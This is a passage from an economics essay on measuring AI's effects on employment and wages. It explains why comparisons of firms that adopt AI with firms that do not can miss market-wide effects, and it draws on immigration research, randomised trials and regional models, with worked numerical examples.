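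Cuts made before adoption could distort some of these studies more than others. Kharazian and colleagues use the month before adoption as their baseline and later adopters for comparison, so their estimates would miss early cuts in either group. Bonin and colleagues take their baseline from 2021 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT, which keeps adopters' early cuts out of the baseline but requires a long extrapolation. In the study of contract reviews, firms still waiting for a review may already have slowed their hiring because they expected Copilot, and the true effect would then be larger than 29 per cent. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that their null result could have the same problem. If Danish employers cut hiring because they expected AI, whether or not they had adopted it, the two groups would look alike. They answer that they find no effect for either workplaces or occupations,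 and that almost no workers, 0.5 per cent of non-users and 2.3 per cent of users, thought that chatbots had changed their earnings. But the survey did not include graduates who never got a job.

There is some evidence that employers act in anticipation of AI. Junior employment at the adopters that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were hiring less for jobs they expected to automate soon. Their results show no fall in the eight quarters before a firm first advertised for an integrator, but this does not rule out anticipation, because the advertisement is itself an early step. A firm that wants someone to introduce AI may stop recruiting juniors long before that person has finished.

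Executives' forecasts support the same conclusion. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment at their firm in the past three years. On average, the managers expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Under the formula for a tool that raises each worker's output, these forecasts correspond to an η of roughly 0.5. Such a tool adds jobs only when η is above 1. Employees at similar firms expected employment to rise by 0.5 per cent.

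A manager who expects to need fewer people in three years has a reason to hire fewer now, most easily by taking fewer graduates. If the forecast is wrong, the firm will have to hire again, and the fall in junior hiring would prove temporary even if researchers had measured it correctly.

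## From one firm to a whole occupation

Firms with AI and firms without it recruit from the same pool of experts and often sell to the same customers, so AI at one firm can change employment at another. Comparing the two groups can therefore measure the gap between them correctly but give the wrong estimate of AI's effect on employment in the whole occupation.

Suppose an occupation's employers are all the same size, half of them get AI, and employment at every employer would have stayed the same without it. The table gives two possible outcomes.

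| Change in employment | Other firms lose customers | Other firms absorb the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with AI | −2% | −6% |
| Firms without AI | −8% | +6% |
| Gap between them | +6 points | −12 points |
| Whole occupation | −5% | 0% |

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can mislead about the effect on the whole occupation. If the firms with AI cut their prices and win business from the others, they shrink less than their rivals, so AI looks like a complement even if the occupation has lost one job in 20. AI can also look like a strong substitute when the occupation has lost no jobs, because the experts let go by the firms with AI have found work at the other firms.

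The loss of customers follows from the difference between one firm's η and its industry's. In the tax example, cheaper AI increases the number of experts employed if η is 4 and reduces it if η is 1.5. Both values can be right in the same market, because η can be 4 for a firm that cuts its price alone and 1.5 for the industry when all its firms cut prices together.

In both outcomes,

change in the occupation = change at firms without AI + share of workers at firms with AI × gap

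which gives −8 + 0.5 × 6 = −5 when other firms lose customers and 6 + 0.5 × (−12) = 0 when they absorb the staff. A comparison of firms supplies the gap. It cannot supply the change that AI caused at firms without AI, because every firm in the market felt the effects. This is the missing intercept. On a graph of employment against AI use, the comparison gives the slope of the line but not how far AI has raised or lowered the whole line.

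Employer surveys can miss jobs lost to competitors that use AI. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* reports that more than 95 per cent of firms in a US Census Bureau survey said AI had not affected their employment. But a firm that lost a contract to a cheaper rival may not know that the rival used AI.

### Relative and total effects

Research on immigration has the same problem, and Dustmann and Schönberg set out what each common type of estimate measures. In their basic model, firms combine capital with low-skilled and high-skilled labour. An inflow of immigrants makes labour as a whole more plentiful, which lowers everyone's pay until investment catches up. It also makes the group that most immigrants join more plentiful than the other, which lowers that group's relative pay. Their result can be written as

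wage change of a group = common effect − (inflow into the group − average inflow) ÷ (σ + ε)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups, and ε is the labour supply elasticity, the percentage rise in the number of natives willing to work there when pay rises by 1 per cent. Inflows are percentages of native employment.

Suppose that immigration increases the number of graduates by 10 per cent and adds nobody to the rest of the workforce. Suppose also that graduates earn half of all wages, capital earns a third of national income, σ is 2 and ε is zero. The average inflow, weighted by wages, is then 5 per cent, and the results are as follows.

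| | Graduates' pay | Other workers' pay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment catches up fully | −2.5% | +2.5% | −5 points |
| The stock of capital stays fixed | −4.2% | +0.8% | −5 points |

A researcher who compares graduates with other workers finds −5 in both cases and learns about σ and ε, but not about the 1.7 per cent that everyone loses when capital is fixed.

Each design for studying AI has a close relative in research on immigration.

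| Design in immigration research | What the estimate measures | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with large and small inflows | Total effect on a region, if other regions are unaffected | Regions with high and low AI adoption |
| Skill groups within the same region | Effect on one group relative to another | Occupations with high and low exposure in the same industry or firm |
| Experience groups with the same education, nationwide | Effect on one experience group relative to another | Young and older workers in the same occupation |
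| Firms that win and lose a visa lottery | Effect on a firm at the going market wage | Trials among firms, or firms that adopt AI earlier because of a contract review |
| A model of the whole economy | Total effect, if the model's assumptions hold | The same |

Controls that make a comparison more credible often remove more of the total effect. For example, comparing occupations within the same firm and year filters out the effect of losing a customer, but it also filters out any jobs that AI added or removed across the whole firm.

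### Where the adjustment goes

Some of the effects that firm comparisons miss occur abroad. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon, 2020) linked visa records to data on American multinationals and their foreign offices. For every visa the government refused, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad, and the most globalised ones hired 0.9. According to NBER's summary, *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), firms that had depended heavily on the visa expanded their foreign staff by 27 per cent more than other multinationals after the 2004 cut. Most of the growth was in India, China and Canada.

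The estimate per refused visa comes from the gap between the visas a firm requested and those it received in the lottery years. Like the similar measure for cities, this gap reflects demand as well as luck, so some of the hiring abroad might have happened anyway. Still, the study helps explain why companies did not replace the missing visa workers with natives, since part of the work had left the country.

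AI can lead firms to move work abroad or bring it home. A firm in a country that bans a model could send work to an office where the model is legal. An American bank might use AI for work that its programmers in India used to do. It would cut jobs only in India, and a study of American payrolls would find no effect.

Skilled immigration into one occupation can also affect workers in others. Bound, Khanna and Morales (2018), in *Understanding the Economic Impact of the H-1B Program on the United States*, built a model of the American economy during the internet boom and fitted it to data for 1994 to 2001. They then reran it with the number of foreign computer scientists held at its 1994 level. They estimated that for every 100 foreign computer scientists who came, between 33 and 61 Americans worked in other graduate occupations instead of computer science. Computer scientists' wages in 2001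 were 2.6 to 5.1 per cent lower than they would have been without the inflow, and fewer students chose the subject. Other graduates earned 0.04 to 0.28 per cent more, because firms with more computer scientists also needed more graduates in other jobs.

These Americans were not out of work, so unemployment figures would not have shown the change. Comparing employment between occupations would have exaggerated it. If 10 of 100 programmers join an occupation of 100 analysts, programming shrinks by 10 per cent and analysis grows by 10 per cent, so the gap is 20 points, twice the loss in programming. Comparing pay would have understated the effect on programmers' wages, because the programmers who switched would also have pushed down analysts' wages.

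Koca similarly argues that AI exposure scores leave out the movement of workers between occupations. This movement softens the loss for people whom AI replaces, but it can harm people whose work AI does not touch. The size of both effects depends on how easily people can change jobs. If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer people, as employers along the Czech border did in response to immigration, the newcomers to less exposed occupations will mainly be graduates who would once have become programmers.

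Customers also gain from a larger supply of experts. Bound and colleagues report that, in the same model, immigration raised the output of information technology by 1.9 to 2.5 per cent and lowered its price. A dentist benefits from cheaper software as much as a programmer does, so comparing their wages cannot reveal the gain. AI that makes legal advice or accounting cheaper would have the same hidden benefit. The money that customers save may also create jobs far from the firms that use AI.

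### Why wages are the hardest outcome

Suppose a city has 10,000 lawyers, and their pay falls by 1 per cent for every 2 per cent fall in demand for them. A firm with 100 lawyers adopts AI and cuts ten of their jobs. Demand across the city falls by 0.1 per cent, and pay falls by 0.05 per cent at every firm, with or without AI. If firms employing half of the city's lawyers adopt AI and cut the same share of jobs, pay falls by 2.5 per cent, again at every firm. In both cases, a comparison of firms with and without AI finds no difference in pay, however easily AI replaces lawyers.

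The lack of a pay gap between Danish firms that had adopted AI and firms that had not is therefore weak evidence that AI does not affect pay. This argument is exact only if workers can move freely between employers. In practice, an expert with few other offers may have to accept less from a firm that needs fewer experts. Census records from the visa lottery did show pay changing at the winning firms, so comparing firms can detect some effects on wages, but it misses changes in the market wage.

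Comparing whole regions or occupations captures the market wage, but average pay can hide a fall in that wage if the people still in work are more productive than before, as happened along the Czech border. Dustmann and Schönberg describe how researchers divide a change in average pay into three parts: the change for people employed throughout, the effect of those who leave and the effect of those who arrive. Only the first part shows how pay for a given worker's time changed. Measuring it requires records that follow individuals over time, which most public surveys do not provide.

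Pay also moves slowly, because employers rarely cut salaries. Suppose AI means that salaries in an occupation must fall by 10 per cent relative to other occupations before employers will fill all their posts. If employers freeze pay while salaries elsewhere rise by 3 per cent a year, the adjustment takes between three and four years. Until then, employers cut hiring, so a study that ends after two years overstates the effect on jobs and understates the effect on pay. The first sign would be slower growth in pay. Ahn and Carollo found something like this in American data, where the positive effect of AI on wage growth weakened markedly after large language models arrived.

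When demand for an occupation falls, licensing that limits entry, as in medicine, makes pay fall more. But licensing can also protect pay, because AI may otherwise make the occupation easier to enter. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) models how AI can raise an occupation's wage by making workers more productive and lower it by enlarging the pool of people who can do the work. Suppose that software enables paralegals to draft sound wills. If the law lets them sell wills, they compete with every lawyer in that market, including those at firms without the software. If only lawyers may sell wills, the software just makes lawyers faster. Comparing firms with and without the software would miss the new competition. Lawyers' pay could rise in one country and fall in another that has the same software but different rules.

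The effects of hiring fewer juniors take longest to appear. Imagine an occupation of 1,000 people. Each year 25 people join, and each works five years as a junior and 35 as a senior before retiring. Suppose employers permanently cut recruitment by a fifth, to 20 a year.

| Years after the cut | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 875 |
| 5 | 100 | 875 |
| 15 | 100 | 825 |
| 40 | 100 | 700 |

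For the first five years the number of seniors does not change. It then falls slowly, because 25 retire each year and only 20 replace them. If firms still want 875 seniors, seniors' pay will rise, and AI will look like a complement to senior staff because it reduced the number of people trained to replace them. If AI has meanwhile learned to do senior work, there may be no shortage. No study of the years since 2022 can distinguish these cases, because the juniors employers did not hire would only now be approaching promotion.

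### Randomising how many firms get access

An experiment can measure spillovers if it randomises both who gets the treatment and what share of each market gets it. A French trial of help for unemployed graduates is the model for this design. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) suspected that such help might only move some job seekers ahead of others in the queue. They sorted 235 local employment areas into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned the areas to have private agencies offer help to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible job seekers, with one area at each level. They then randomly chose which individuals would receive the offer.

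Eight months later, among people without work at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than neighbours who were not offered it. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference. But the neighbours were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas where nobody got help, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Compared with those areas, the offer raised a person's chances by only about 0.4 points, so most of the apparent gain came from a drop in the neighbours' chances. According to the research centre J-PAL, even the advantage over the neighbours had disappeared after a year.

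A similar trial of AI would offer it to no law firms in some cities, half the firms in others and all of them in the rest. In the opening example in which other firms lose customers, firms without AI in the half-treated cities would shrink by 8 per cent compared with firms in the untreated cities, and this difference is the missing intercept for a city.

The French trial also shows how difficult this is. Only 35 per cent of those offered help accepted it, and eligible graduates made up an average of 19 per cent of young job seekers. Raising the share offered help from a quarter to three-quarters therefore directly affected less than a tenth of the people competing for jobs. Even with 235 areas, Crépon and colleagues could not tell whether displacement grew with the share of people offered help.

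In a trial of AI, the number of cities matters more than the number of firms. Suppose that employment growth in an occupation has a standard deviation of 5 per cent across cities, and that AI changes employment by 3 per cent where every firm uses it. By the formula used for the firm lottery, researchers need about 44 cities with full access and 44 without. If the offer of access raises AI use by only 30 percentage points and the effect on employment shrinks in proportion, they need about 485 of each, or 970 in total. The United States has only 722 commuting zones, the areas within which most people both live and work.

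Keeping AI out of a city would be harder still, since firms can buy it from any supplier. The method also assumes effects stay within the area. That is reasonable for hospitals and perhaps family lawyers. But a software company that gets AI in Denver may take customers from one in Boston, and Boston, the untreated city, would then lose jobs too.

### Regional and national differences in access

Without an experiment, researchers can compare regions that use AI to different degrees. Huang (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the 722 commuting zones between 2010 and 2021, before generative AI spread. A booming area may both adopt AI and hire, so Huang predicted each area's adoption from its industries in 1990 and from the use of AI by the same industries in Europe. Where adoption was one standard deviation higher, the employed share of the population fell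 by 0.98 percentage points more, and wages by 2.3 per cent more.

These are effects on one region relative to another. If AI raised profits and incomes nationwide, and people everywhere spent more, every region gained jobs that the comparison doesn't show.

Regional designs will also be hard to apply to generative AI, because highly exposed work, such as the clerical jobs that the research institute Brookings mentions, is spread so evenly across the country. Goldschlag reports that the Census Bureau withholds about 28 per cent of the state-level figures in its fortnightly business survey to protect confidentiality. A change in the survey's wording in November 2025 also raised the measured share of firms using AI from 10 to 17 per cent, which complicates comparisons over time.

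Comparing countries captures effects that spread within a country, but there are few countries to compare, they differ in much besides AI, and the comparison requires a real difference in their access to it. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) studied the United States and the European Union and found that early-career employment had contracted in both since 2022, with larger relative declines in more exposed occupations. The shared pattern makes it less likely that the cause is purely American, such as the change in the research tax deduction. But chatbots reached both economies at about the same time, and the study compares groups within firms, so it does not measure how many jobs AI added or removed in either economy.

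### Models fitted to firm-level estimates

A researcher who cannot measure the missing intercept has to calculate it, most simply by putting an assumed value into the formula for the whole occupation. If half the workers are at firms with AI and those firms fall 12 points behind the others, the occupation loses nothing when the other firms absorb all the staff those firms lose, 6 per cent when the other firms are unaffected, and 9 per cent when the other firms shrink by 3 per cent because they lose customers.

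Economists can use models to calculate the outcome instead of guessing it. Carpena and Galle (2026) show in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* that it depends on σ, η and how readily workers change occupation, and that this last factor determines how unequally the gains and losses are spread.

Huang fitted a model of the American economy to reproduce the regional estimates exactly, then used it to calculate the national effect. If one more firm in every thousand adopts AI, the estimated change ranges from −0.20 to +0.15 percentage points for the employed share of the population, and from −0.8 to +1.0 per cent for wages. The sign depends mainly on how much AI is assumed to cut costs. With small savings, AI replaces workers without making products much cheaper. With savings of 27 per cent, which Huang considers fairly optimistic, the employed share rises by 0.14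 points, even though regions that adopt more AI lose jobs relative to others.

The size of these effects is hard to believe. Scaled up proportionally, they imply that if ten more firms in every hundred adopted AI, the employed share of the population would rise by 14 percentage points. The model may help explain why regional and national effects can have opposite signs, but it is not a reliable guide to how many jobs AI will add.

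Models of immigration depend on their assumptions in the same way. In an earlier version of their work, Bound and colleagues found that displacement of American computer scientists depended crucially on how strongly demand responds to wages. They had no credible way to estimate that response, so they tried several values. Their later model derives it from the market for technology products, but they still had to choose between three values for one key parameter. That is why their estimate of displacement runs from 33 to 61.

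A lottery among firms would only partly narrow the choice. The change in expert employment, its main result, depends on both σ and η, so researchers would have to take a value for one from other studies to estimate the other, as Mahajan and colleagues did for visas. Recording the firms' prices and sales as well as their staff would help to estimate η. That estimate would still apply only to a firm that cuts its price while its rivals do not. To predict what happens when all firms cut their prices, researchers would also need to know how many of the firm's new customers came from its rivals.
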